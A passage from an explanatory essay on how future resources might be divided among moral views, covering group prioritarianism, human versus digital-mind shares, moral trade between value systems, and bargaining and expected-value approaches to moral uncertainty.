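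Even a single 0.01% share may be too much to give up for someone who is unsure which view is right. Forethought notes that the importance of satisfying modest views depends on how one compares them with views on which value has no limit. Suppose a planner has equal confidence in the humanist and utilitarian views, and counts the humanists' best future as worth 1 and the utilitarians' as worth M. Giving humanists 0.01% gains 0.91 by the humanist standard and loses 0.0001M by the utilitarian one. If she maximises expected value, she should give them the share only if M is below about 9,100. If she thinks 20 billion galaxies of bliss would be a million times as important as a human utopia, she should refuse unless she gets something in return.

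### Group prioritarianism

In the arguments so far, the human share has been a concession by people who care about total well-being. Under the theory of group prioritarianism, a world with a human share is better in itself, although well-being is still the only thing of value.

Most theories that count only well-being favour replacing humans one at a time with super-beneficiaries. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Every replacement would raise both total and average well-being, so total and average utilitarians should continue until no humans are left.

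Ordinary prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, leads to the same result. If a life's contribution is the square root of its well-being, a human life with a well-being of 1 contributes 1, while the ten replacements contribute 10 each.

Group prioritarianism applies diminishing returns to groups instead of individuals. Let x_s and x_h be the shares of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and humans. The functions w_s and w_h give the total well-being that each group gets from its share. The value of the outcome is

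O = g(w_s(x_s)) + g(w_h(x_h)),

where g rises more and more slowly. Once super-beneficiaries have an enormous amount of well-being, extra resources may do more good with humans, even though humans use them less efficiently.

Suppose super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient as humans. If g is the square root, the best human share is 1/(k + 1). This is about 0.1% when k is 1,000 and about 0.01% when k is 10,000, which matches the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom proposed. But if g is the logarithm, the best human share is one half, regardless of k.

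The function also determines how bad it would be to leave humans out. With the square root and k set to 10,000, a world without humans has a value of 100 and the best split has a value of 100.005. Replacing humanity would lower the world's value by only one part in 20,000, so a slight practical inconvenience could justify it. With the logarithm, human extinction would be infinitely bad. Neither function fits the view that replacing humanity would be a serious loss that one could still weigh against other losses.

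The results also depend on which groups count. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, it allows replacement again. Under the logarithmic version, dividing super-beneficiaries into 99 groups would cut the best human share from 50% to 1%. One could recognise only distinctions that explain large differences in well-being, and the distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries would qualify. But the theory has no full account of groups, and its supporters would settle hard cases partly by asking which allocations seem better. Someone who doubts that humans deserve a separate share could therefore reject the grouping.

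Another difficulty is that dividing a group can appear to improve the world. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of well-being begins to oppress its bald members slightly, creating one group with 490 units and another with 500. If each group's value is the square root of its well-being, the society's total value rises from 31.6 to 44.5. Group prioritarians can avoid this result by refusing to compare populations that contain different groups. But then they can't say that the oppression makes things worse, or whether adding super-beneficiaries to a human world makes it better. To compare a world where humans have been replaced with one that still has them, they must also treat extinct humanity as a group with zero well-being.

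Giving priority to groups can also be unfair to individuals. A few very happy royals may have less total well-being than a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If g levels off quickly enough, adding one mediocre life to the royal group could then be better than doubling the well-being of everyone else. Group prioritarianism shows that a theory based on well-being can support a human share, but it does so by weighting groups in ways that many people would reject in other cases.

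### Is the human share a form of discrimination?

Even a 0.01% share of 20 billion galaxies would give 8 billion humans one galaxy for every 4,000 people. If more than about 80 trillion digital minds shared the rest, they would have less on average than humans, and they could ask why being human should entitle anyone to a larger share.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against two principles. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Ontogeny non-discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. An exact digital emulation of a human brain would therefore have the same moral status as the original, and a rule that reserved galaxies for biological humans would treat the emulation worse for no apparent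 reason.

Mathers notes that the substrate principle is weaker than its name suggests, because it protects digital minds only after people agree that those minds are conscious. Someone who believes that consciousness requires biological neurons could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

Many digital minds would be very different from humans, so treating them differently need not be unfair. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this can't justify giving less to a being with stronger needs or higher moral status. Humans might instead claim a right to favour their own community, as governments do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. However, people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression, and digital minds who worked as our advisers and assistants might belong to our communities more fully than strangers on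 the other side of the world do.

A better test is what rules humans would accept for one another in similar circumstances. Suppose people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child. If such a limit would be fair to humans, a similar limit on copying could be fair to digital minds. This is a good argument for controlling the number of new claimants, but it doesn't explain why existing humans should have a reserved share.

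Need partly explains why a guaranteed share for humans could be fair. Mathers observes that disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't, and few people consider this unfair. Likewise, if humans need more resources than digital minds to live equally well, giving them more need not be discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans with other minorities that society protects at considerable expense, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

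Need could not justify a galaxy for every 4,000 people. Wealth on that scale is more like the Royal Family's, and that comparison will not persuade anyone who objects to inherited privilege. The case for giving humans more than they need depends on moral uncertainty and the wish to avoid conflict. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, since they defend human privileges as a practical compromise whether or not the correct moral theory would endorse those privileges.

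### Minds designed to agree

Digital minds might have no complaint if their designers made them want humans to keep their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who support the arrangement, which would also help keep it stable. They then ask whether it is wrong to secure agreement this way.

Most people accept that parents teach their children to respect them and to follow existing customs. Many would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to instill particular loyalties, because the child would never have had a chance to consider them. Designing a digital mind to respect human property looks more like editing genes than raising a child.

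Shulman and Bostrom reply that human reproduction has a natural default, whereas the creation of a digital mind may have none. Its programmers must give it some preferences, so they might as well choose ones with good consequences. They also argue that an engineered preference could do less harm to a digital mind than to a human. A human whose parents had designed her to please them might feel constant guilt or suppress other wishes. A digital mind could be free of such conflicts, and a mild preference for respecting human interests need not interfere with the rest of its life.

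Without a default, designers can't avoid choosing, but not every choice is acceptable. Programmers who give new minds a preference for human property have an obvious conflict of interest. A parent can't avoid influencing a child either, but she must not raise the child to be her servant.

Removing inner conflict also doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair. Forethought suggests it might still be bad if digital minds enjoyed servitude and never complained. A mind content with 99.99% of all resources is less troubling, since it is hardly a servant. But the same methods could produce minds who would gladly take 0.01% and leave the rest to humans, so their agreement isn't evidence that either split is fair.

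## Trade between value systems

A camp with its own resources can offer another camp something in exchange for what it wants, so it doesn't have to depend on anyone's generosity. The two camps need not agree about which of them is right or what a fair share would be. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are making an ordinary trade, because they could have made the same deal even if they agreed about everything in ethics.

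### Ord's two examples

Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animal suffering, though she also gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to such charities. He thinks animals have no moral importance and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up a little convenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

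Victoria and Paul can trade easily because neither objects to the other's cause. But people on opposite sides of an issue can also trade if there is something else they both value. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity opposing a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. If the charities are equally effective, the two donations cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so each would consider it better to give Oxfam the combined $2,000.

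The two sides needn't be evenly matched. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000 to gun control, he could redirect $1,000 and still give it the other $9,000. If each of them believes their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each thinks the two donations together are worth only $500 to their side. They should still take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own charity.

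Pelc (2025) points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that moral trade differs from ordinary trade in how people feel about their partners' preferences. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries. Victoria, however, would much rather Paul cared about animals, even though his indifference makes him such a good trading partner. One camp can therefore trade with another while thinking the other's values are mistaken and hoping those values disappear.

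### The default

Ord pictures the options open to two parties as points on a graph. The height of a point shows how good the option is by the first party's standard, and its distance to the right shows how good it is by the second's. One point is the *default*, which is what will happen if they reach no agreement. Neither party will accept anything worse than the default by its own standard, so the possible trades are the points above it and to its right.

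The table gives the options for Rebecca and Christopher if both think a dollar given to Oxfam is worth as much as half a dollar given to their own side.

| What they do | Value to Rebecca | Value to Christopher |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives to their own side (default) | $0 | $0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only Christopher gives to Oxfam | $1,500 | −$500 |
| Only Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −$500 | $1,500 |

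The last three options are all Pareto efficient, but only one is better than the default for both Christopher and Rebecca. The outcome of a trade depends as much on the default as on the options. If Christopher had no money to give, Rebecca's donation would go unopposed, and she would have no reason to send any of it to Oxfam. Trade improves on the starting position by each party's standard, but it takes that position as given, including how much each party has to bargain with.

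Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both parties. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on a project of their own. They would achieve more together, but neither wants to give up their own project for the other's. Suppose working alone is worth 4 to each of them, and working together is worth 10 to the one whose project they choose and 3 to the other. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an expected value of 6.5. They could also alternate projects each week, or one could compensate the other by redirecting some charitable donations.

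When several trades would benefit both sides, the graph doesn't show which one they will choose. That depends on how they bargain, and Ord warns that they could lose much of the possible gain in the process.

### Two kinds of trust

The table also shows why moral trade is difficult. Rebecca does best if Christopher keeps the agreement while she secretly breaks it, and Christopher does best if she keeps it while he secretly breaks it. Each needs what Ord calls *factual trust*, confidence that the other party will do what it promised. People who buy fruit need it too, but they can usually inspect the fruit when they pay, whereas Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats.

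The parties can guard against cheating by showing each other receipts once a year and ending the deal if someone has cheated, which gives both a reason to honor it. They can also put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break their word. Moral character helps too, which is slightly awkward for utilitarians. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism (theories that judge acts by their results), a person should take the benefit without keeping their side of the deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise is therefore a safer partner.

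*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. A greengrocer obviously would not have given the vegetables away. But Paul might have been about to give up meat, in which case Victoria gets nothing in return, and even Paul may not know whether he would have done so. Receipts and contracts can't settle this, and a longer agreement makes the problem worse, since nobody can say what Paul would have been eating in ten years' time. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in deals that last a year or so, between people who trust each other's honest judgement.

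If people expect offers, they may change their behaviour to attract them. Someone who doesn't care about animals could take up eating meat, hoping a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could use up much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts it could make trade harmful overall, because people who believed their offers were making things worse would stop offering.

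### Vote swaps and Repledge

Vote swaps are the moral trades best known to the general public. In the 2000 US presidential election, some voters in swing states preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush, while some voters in safe states put Gore first and Nader second. If two such people each voted for the other's favourite, Gore gained a vote where it could affect the result, and Nader's national total stayed the same. His supporters cared about that total because 5% of the national vote would have brought him federal funding four years later.

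Thousands of people posted such offers in 2000 and 2004 on sites including Nader Trader and VotePair. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled in *Porter v. Bowen* that the First Amendment protects honest vote swaps that involve no money. Swappers had to trust each other to vote as agreed, since the ballot is secret.

Eric Zolt, a tax law professor at UCLA, set up the site Repledge before the 2012 election to arrange trades like Rebecca and Christopher's between political donors. Donors would pledge money to the Republicans or the Democrats and name a charity. The site would match pledges to the two parties against each other, send the matched money to the charities and give the rest to the party with more pledges. If one party had $6 million in pledges and the other had $4 million, charities would get $8 million and the first party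 would get $2 million. Because the site would hold the money, donors would not need to trust one another to pay.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) split 3–3 on whether this was legal, and the site came down before anyone traded. Ord's account ends there, but Zolt (2015) tried again in *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request*, asking the FEC to consider a platform that would remove equal sums from opposing candidates. The FEC allowed it in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). According to Pelc, Repledge still never ran, because it lacked the money. In 2012, Zolt had estimated that it would cost $2 million, mostly for a system to handle credit card payments.

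Most later plans have not been carried out. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* page lists several, including a 2020 post by Eric Neyman on moving money from politics to charity and a 2024 post by Pete Rowlett on counterfactual trust. Trades between organisations and governments have a better record. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such "debt-for-nature" swaps since then. In Ord's terms these are mixed moral trades, because one side gains something it values morally and the other gains at least partly in money.

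Repledge doesn't seem to have stopped for lack of public interest. In 2024 Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone with $100 for the opposite cause, and asked whether both would give to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. Of those asked about donations to parties, 86.2% said yes, as did 73% of those asked about donations on abortion. In the last days before the November election, Pelc asked 2,139 Democrats and Republicans a similar question, with public parks as the charity, and about 83% agreed.

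Nobody in these surveys gave up their own money, so the figures are weak evidence of how many would really trade. Strong partisans, the people most likely to donate, were also the least keen. In the second survey, 78% of them accepted, compared with 88% of moderates. When Pelc asked the first group what might make them hesitate, a quarter chose distrust of the other donor, the most common specific worry. Fewer objected to making any deal over moral or political beliefs. Reading about vote trading in Congress made people less willing to trade, though Pelc had expected it to make the idea seem normal.

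Pelc's model suggests why distrust should matter most to strong partisans. Each donor's payoff is γ, the strength of their partisanship, times the difference between what their own party and the other party receive, plus α times what the charity receives. If both give $100 to their parties, the political effects cancel and each gets 0. If both give the money to the charity instead, each gets 200α, so the value of an honest deal doesn't depend on γ. But a donor who cheats while the other keeps the bargain gains an extra 100(γ − α), so stronger views make cheating more tempting. The opponent's commitment doesn't appear in this payoff, and it made almost no difference in the survey. Pelc had expected people to be keener to trade with a strongly committed opponent, whose restraint seems to be worth more.

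### Trading galaxies

Forethought considers trade the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, meaning one more than half as good as the best feasible future. Even if only a narrow range of futures is that good, and most people never come to aim at it, a minority who do might be enough if they can get what they need by trading with people who want other things. Forethought has in mind groups with as little as a millionth of all power. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5–10%, partly because of these arguments.

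In the essay's main example, a common-sense majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia and total utilitarians take every other galaxy. Suppose that by default the majority owns 90% of every galaxy and the utilitarians own 10%. If the majority cares only about how much of the Milky Way it has, it starts with 90% of what it wants. The utilitarians, who value all galaxies equally, start with 10%. The utilitarians then trade their tenth of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other 20 billion galaxies. The majority now has everything it wants, and the utilitarians have all but one part in 20 billion of what they want.

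The utilitarians would have accepted much less, since anything over a tenth of a galaxy elsewhere would have left them better off than the default. They get the rest only if the majority has no better use for it and doesn't demand more in return. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) instead describes a hypothetical auction in which people with modest wants bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, and distant galaxies go cheaply to the few who care about them.

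Location is only one difference that makes trade worthwhile. Forethought lists three others:

- Type of resource. Some groups may want rocky planets warm enough to live on, or especially beautiful regions of space, while others can use any matter.
- Time. A group that wants to benefit people alive today needs resources soon. A patient group could let it have them now in return for a larger amount later.
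- Risk. Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose there is an even chance that a cluster of 300 galaxies is free. A cautious group might prefer 100 galaxies that are certainly free, and a group with linear values would gladly take the cluster, which is worth 150 galaxies to it on average.

Differences in factual beliefs, which explain much of today's trade in shares, would motivate less trade if everyone had superintelligent advice. Superintelligence could also make trade easier by finding promising deals, cutting their cost and making contracts impossible to break. That would largely solve the problem of factual trust. It would do less for counterfactual trust, since a camp could still misrepresent what it would have done with its galaxies without a deal. At worst, a camp might plan something terrible so that others would offer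 it resources to stop. Forethought regards such threats as a serious danger to trade between value systems.

### Why linear camps gain little from each other

The Milky Way deal works because one side is easy to satisfy. The utilitarian and knowledge camps, by contrast, both have linear values, so if each owned half of all resources, each would score 0.5, where 1 is the best possible future by its own standard. If all galaxies are equally useful and each camp uses its own separately, no exchange of galaxies can benefit both, because their scores always add up to 1.

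This could easily be the usual case. Once very rich people have satisfied their modest wants, they may turn to whatever they can never have enough of. Forethought thinks that long reflection might also make linear values more common.

Camps that value resources linearly can still gain from trade if they value different kinds of resources differently. Suppose that half of all resources are near bright stars and half are in cold, dark regions. The utilitarians value each cold unit at 1.2 and each bright unit at 0.8, and the knowledge camp does the reverse. If each camp owns half of both kinds, each scores 0.5. If the utilitarians take all the cold resources and the knowledge camp takes all the bright ones, each scores 0.6.

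The camps can gain more by pooling their resources to create a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that serves two views better than dividing the resources between them would. Forethought's example is a society of very blissful and very wise beings, which might please both hedonists and people who value wisdom for its own sake. If such a society is worth 0.7 per unit of resources to both the utilitarians and the knowledge camp, and they put everything into it, each camp scores 0.7 instead of 0.5.

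The camps don't need equal shares for this to work. If the utilitarians own 80%, they will refuse to put everything into the hybrid, because their score would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. But if half of all resources go to the hybrid and the other half to pure pleasure, the utilitarians score 0.85, and the knowledge camp scores 0.35 instead of 0.2. Two linear camps that both own something can always gain this way if the hybrid's values to them add up to more than 1, the total of their scores under a plain division. This comparison doesn't require weighing pleasure against knowledge. If a hybrid is worth 0.4 to each camp, the values add up to only 0.8, so no mixture that includes it can make both better off.

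Whether good hybrids exist is therefore crucial, and Forethought doubts that they do. If each view's ideal is very specific, a compromise will probably be far from both. A good compromise is even less likely on Moorhouse and MacAskill's fat-tailed picture of value, in which the best use of resources is far better than nearly all others. If nearly everything scores below 0.001 by each camp's standard, a good hybrid would have to be a rare exception by both standards at once. Good hybrids seem more likely between camps whose ideals leave some details open. For example, a utilitarian who needs minds to be blissful, but doesn't mind what they are blissful about, could let the knowledge camp decide that.

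With more camps, a shared good doesn't have to be so valuable to each. Suppose ten linear camps each own a tenth of all resources, and all consider some shared good 0.3 times as good per unit as their own favourite use. Each camp scores 0.1 if they all fund their own favourite uses, but 0.3 if they all fund the shared good. According to Forethought, if a unit of the shared good is worth m to everyone, at least 1/m parties with equal resources must take part for them to benefit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers this kind of deal especially promising for linear camps, since other forms of moral trade work less well for them. But each camp would do better by spending its own tenth on its favourite use while the others funded the shared good, so the agreement has to bind everyone.

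Ordinary examples of moral trade can overstate the prospects for trade over future resources. Pelc argues that if each person cared about only one issue, perfect trade would satisfy people as fully as universal agreement would. A vegetarian could use only open-source software, and an open-source enthusiast could stop eating meat, with no loss to either cause. This works because one person can do both. But if one camp wants to fill every galaxy with pleasure and another wants to fill them all with libraries, they will compete for every galaxy even if each is indifferent to the other's aim.

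### Similar views can be worse partners

People whose views seem similar may gain less from trading with each other than people whose views seem far apart. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both believe worship is the most important thing in the world, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. If no act of worship can honour both gods, there is no hybrid good that Annie and Bob both value, and each gets only the temples built with their own share of resources.

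Annie and Claudia might do much better. Suppose that worship in an unspoiled forest is 0.8 times as good as Annie's ideal and 0.9 times as good as Claudia's. The two values add up to 1.7, so both gain a great deal if they pool equal shares. Bob could make the same deal with Claudia.

Agreement on what is important can therefore increase competition, because both parties want the same resources for incompatible purposes. But if Annie and Bob came to think that a hymn without names would please both gods, they would become excellent partners. Whether the parties compete or cooperate depends on how well one use of resources can serve both views, and comparing their general principles may not reveal this.

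A less fanciful case is the dispute between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for successors quite unlike us. Moorhouse suggests in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that there may be room for trade between them. If the first group only wants its own part of the universe to remain human, it is like the common-sense majority and could do very well. If it thinks every galaxy without human values is a waste, the two groups compete for every galaxy, as the rival worshippers do.

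### Gains for the traders and for the correct view

So far "better" has meant better by the standards of the people who trade. If some moral view is correct, a trade can meet those standards and achieve nothing of real value. Suppose the utilitarian and knowledge camps move from 0.5 each to 0.7 each, but the correct view is that only beauty matters. The future could be as worthless as before. Forethought therefore distinguishes three things: how much the parties gain from trade, how much the correct view gains, and how good the future is by the correct view after the trade. Someone who cares about the correct view should care most about the last. Someone unsure which view is correct also has reason to want most views to gain.

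A simple model in Forethought's article on moral diversity shows how much difference trade could make. It has three groups: *bodhisattvas*, who are strongly committed to the correct values, which are assumed to be linear; *rivals*, whose linear values conflict with these; and *easygoers*, who have modest wants. Suppose that in every 10,000 people there is one bodhisattva, one rival and 9,998 easygoers, all with equal resources. Without trade, the bodhisattvas control 0.01% of all resources, and the future reaches 0.01% of its potential by the correct standard. If the easygoers sell the distant galaxies, the bodhisattvas and rivals end up with about half of all resources each, and the future reaches about 50% of its potential.

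Almost all of that gain comes from the easygoers. Once they have sold, the outcome depends on the ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals, and it falls to about 9% with ten rivals for every bodhisattva. Nobody knows what the ratio would be. Forethought guesses only roughly that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population, and not every altruist will have the correct values. If very few people hold power, there may be no bodhisattva among them to trade.

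Ord notes that, just as ordinary trade can harm bystanders, a moral trade may make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it. In the Milky Way deal, the common-sense majority might otherwise have left its distant galaxies untouched. Trading them to utilitarians brings them into use, which is very bad by the standards of anyone who values pristine space.

Ord concedes that nothing guarantees a good result. But if people of all moral views trade, he thinks it very unlikely that the harm to outsiders would outweigh the benefits, since many trades will also please people who had no part in them. Similarly, he argues that even if nobody holds the correct moral view, people's actual views probably cluster near it, so improving the world by their standards will usually improve it by the correct one. If our views systematically pointed away from the truth, moral education,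 practical reasoning and strength of will would do harm too, and moral trade would be a minor concern by comparison.

This is a reasonable defence of trades like Victoria and Paul's, but it gives less assurance about distant galaxies. If the correct view demands something very specific, people whose views are close to it could still use almost all resources badly, and trade would make those bad uses more efficient. Ord's argument about outsiders also depends on the assumption that people of every view can trade. Animals own nothing, and digital minds may own nothing either, so they would depend on others caring enough to give up resources to protect them. Forethought is fairly optimistic about this where protection takes few resources. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, a minority that cares about it could secure large improvements by offering little in return.

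## Shares set by confidence in each moral view

Someone who controls everything has nobody to trade with, but she may still want to split her resources because she is unsure which moral view is right. Suppose her *credences*, the probabilities she assigns to each view being correct, are 80% for the utilitarian view and 20% for the humanist view. She chooses a share x of her resources to use as the humanist view recommends and puts the rest to utilitarian use. The result is worth 1 − x by the utilitarian standard and x/(x + c) by the humanist standard, where c is 0.00001, as in the earlier example of three camps.

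She could act on the view she finds most likely and give the humanists nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, object that the result of this rule depends on how finely one divides up views. If she split utilitarianism into five versions and had 16% credence in each, humanism would become her favourite view and humans would get everything, although she would be no more confident in humanism than before. The rule also ignores how much better or worse each view considers the alternatives.

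### Maximising expected value

The most popular method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The planner multiplies an option's value under each view by her credence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If both scales run from 0 to 1, she maximises

V = 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x/(x + c).

Each extra unit for the humanists lowers the first term by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.2c/(x + c)². The best share is where the two are equal:

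0.2c/(x + c)² = 0.8, so x = √(0.25c) − c ≈ 0.00157.

The humanists therefore get about 0.16% of everything, or 31 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. This division achieves 99.4% of the maximum value by humanist standards and 99.8% by utilitarian standards. The humanist share is small mainly because humanist value levels off after relatively few galaxies. Raising her credence in humanism from 20% to 50% would only double the share, to 0.32%.

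A linear view with 20% credence would get nothing. If the knowledge camp's view replaces humanism, expected value is 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x, which falls by 0.6 for every unit that goes to knowledge.

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers this a serious fault. He imagines a banker who plans to give away her earnings. She has 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in a view that favours charities for future generations. Each view implies that a dollar does five times as much good at its preferred charities as at the others. If h% goes to health, expected value is

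0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h,

so she should give everything to health. Lloyd finds it more plausible that she should divide the money 60/40.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case and accept that many people are strongly drawn to splitting. They suggest that either the returns to each cause diminish, in which case maximising expected value can also recommend a split, or the intuition is mistaken. The choice between these explanations matters a great deal for galaxies, since returns don't diminish on a linear view.

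### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, doubted that one could simply apply standard decision theory to moral uncertainty, because many moral theories say that people should not always maximise expected utility. He suggested that a planner imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the planner's credence in it, and then do whatever the parliament decides.

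Here the parliament has 80 utilitarians and 20 humanists, so under majority rule the utilitarians would win every vote and take everything. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. If each side voted for its own ideal, the utilitarians would have an 80% chance of getting all the galaxies and the humanists a 20% chance.

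Both sides would prefer a deal to that gamble. The humanist delegates can expect only 20% of their maximum from the vote, so they would accept any share x above c/4, or 0.00025%, since x/(x + c) is then above 0.2. The utilitarians can expect 80% of theirs, so they would accept any humanist share below 20%. The top of this range is 80,000 times the bottom. The parliament analogy explains why the delegates would compromise, but predicting where in the range they would settle requires a theory of bargaining.

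### Nash bargaining

The standard theory of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1950 that only one solution to a bargaining problem meets four conditions. Rescaling one party's values must not change the outcome, and the outcome must be Pareto efficient. Parties in identical positions must do equally well, and removing an option they would not have chosen must not change the outcome.

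Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of this solution in which credence determines bargaining strength. For two views with credences p₁ and p₂, the planner picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's values under the two views and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the default. If the default is worth zero to both, she maximises

(1 − x)^0.8 × (x/(x + c))^0.2.

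Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

0.8/(1 − x) = 0.2c/(x(x + c)), or x² + 1.25cx − 0.25c = 0.

The positive solution is x ≈ 0.001575, so the humanists get 0.1575%, compared with 0.1571% when she maximises expected value.

The two answers are close because some options are almost ideal by both standards. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the two values. The logarithm of a number close to 1 is roughly that number minus 1, so when both values are close to 1, this is nearly the same as maximising the weighted average of the values themselves. When both views are linear, no option is almost ideal by both, and the two methods give different answers. For the utilitarian and knowledge views, the product is (1 − x)^0.8 × x^0.2, where x is the share for knowledge, and it is highest when x is 20%.

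Nash bargaining thus recommends the split that Lloyd wanted for the banker, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that it does so for the right reason. With two linear views, giving knowledge 20% of the galaxies has the same Nash product as a lottery with a 20% chance of giving it all of them. People who want to divide a donation usually wouldn't be just as happy to let a weighted coin toss decide where the whole sum goes. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected value is the better method. Lloyd is less sure that treating the split and the lottery alike is a mistake.

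### Views as owners

Lloyd's own proposal gives each view an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the planner's resources equal to the planner's credence in that view. Each representative is certain that their view is true, and may spend their share or trade with the others. The planner should do whatever the representatives would do. In the banker's case the representatives have nothing to trade, so she should divide her money 60/40. In the main example the humanist representative starts with 20% of everything, or 4 billion galaxies. Any transfer between the representatives would make one of them worse off, so the humanist keeps the 20%.

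The owners depart from proportional shares when cooperating would leave them better off. In one of Lloyd's cases, two owners whose views have equal credence have 100 units to spend between them on three goods. The first owner values each unit of the three goods at 10, 9 and −10 respectively, and the second at −10, 9 and 10. If each spends their half on their favourite, the total value is 0 by either owner's standard. If they agree to buy only the second good, it is 900. They can also trade across time, with each giving way on the decision that matters less to them.

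*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, combines this idea with Nash's solution by making the proportional split the default. The bargainers accept another split only if both prefer it. The main example has no such split, so the humanists again get 20%.

| Method | Humanist share | Value to humanists, as % of maximum | Value to utilitarians, as % of maximum | Share for a knowledge view with the same credence |
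|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely view | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Expected value, both scales 0 to 1 | 0.16% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining, default of zero | 0.16% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 20% |
| Property rights | 20% | 99.995% | 80% | 20% |

The methods also give different answers about how much the planner should give up to find out which view is right. Lloyd imagines an infallible oracle, and shows that the expected-value maximiser and the owners would give up the same amount for its answer in one simple case, but not in the main example. There, the expected-value maximiser already has an option that is nearly ideal whichever view is right, so she should give up no more than about 0.3% of all resources. But each owner is sure that the oracle will endorse their own view and hand them everything, so both would agree to give up as much as 20%. That is hard to defend as advice to a planner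 who knows that one of the owners is wrong.

Her credences may also change. Lloyd argues that she should then work out the owners' shares and contracts again, as if she had always had her present credences, because her past opinions should not bind her. A donor can do this each year, but it would be much harder to do after someone had turned 4 billion galaxies into something else.

### Worldview diversification

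Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which directs the giving of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, faces a smaller version of this problem. Some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1–10% as much, and the best use of a grant can depend on who is right. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that the organisation divides its money among several worldviews, which are sets of highly debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving.

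Open Philanthropy offered several reasons for spreading its money across worldviews. Doing so can maximise expected value under certain assumptions, including strong uncertainty about which worldview is most reasonable. People with different fundamental values might also agree to this in advance, if none of them knew who would end up with unusually large resources. Having staff who can work on many causes makes it easier to change course later, and may give the organisation more influence on how other people think about philanthropy.

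None of these reasons implies that shares should equal credences. A donor who maximises expected value should equalise marginal values, which could produce almost any split. An agreement made in advance could also take many forms. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) later proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. Each bucket's size would depend on credence, but also on the total value at stake according to each worldview and on possible "fairness agreements" between worldviews.

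Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Moskovitz and Tuna's giving as an apparent case of proportional splitting involving billions of dollars, though they find the stated rationale somewhat imprecise and note that a worldview mixes moral questions with factual ones. The giving shows that careful donors find diversification natural, but it is weaker evidence for proportional shares because the 2018 framework deliberately takes the stakes into account.

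### How much is at stake

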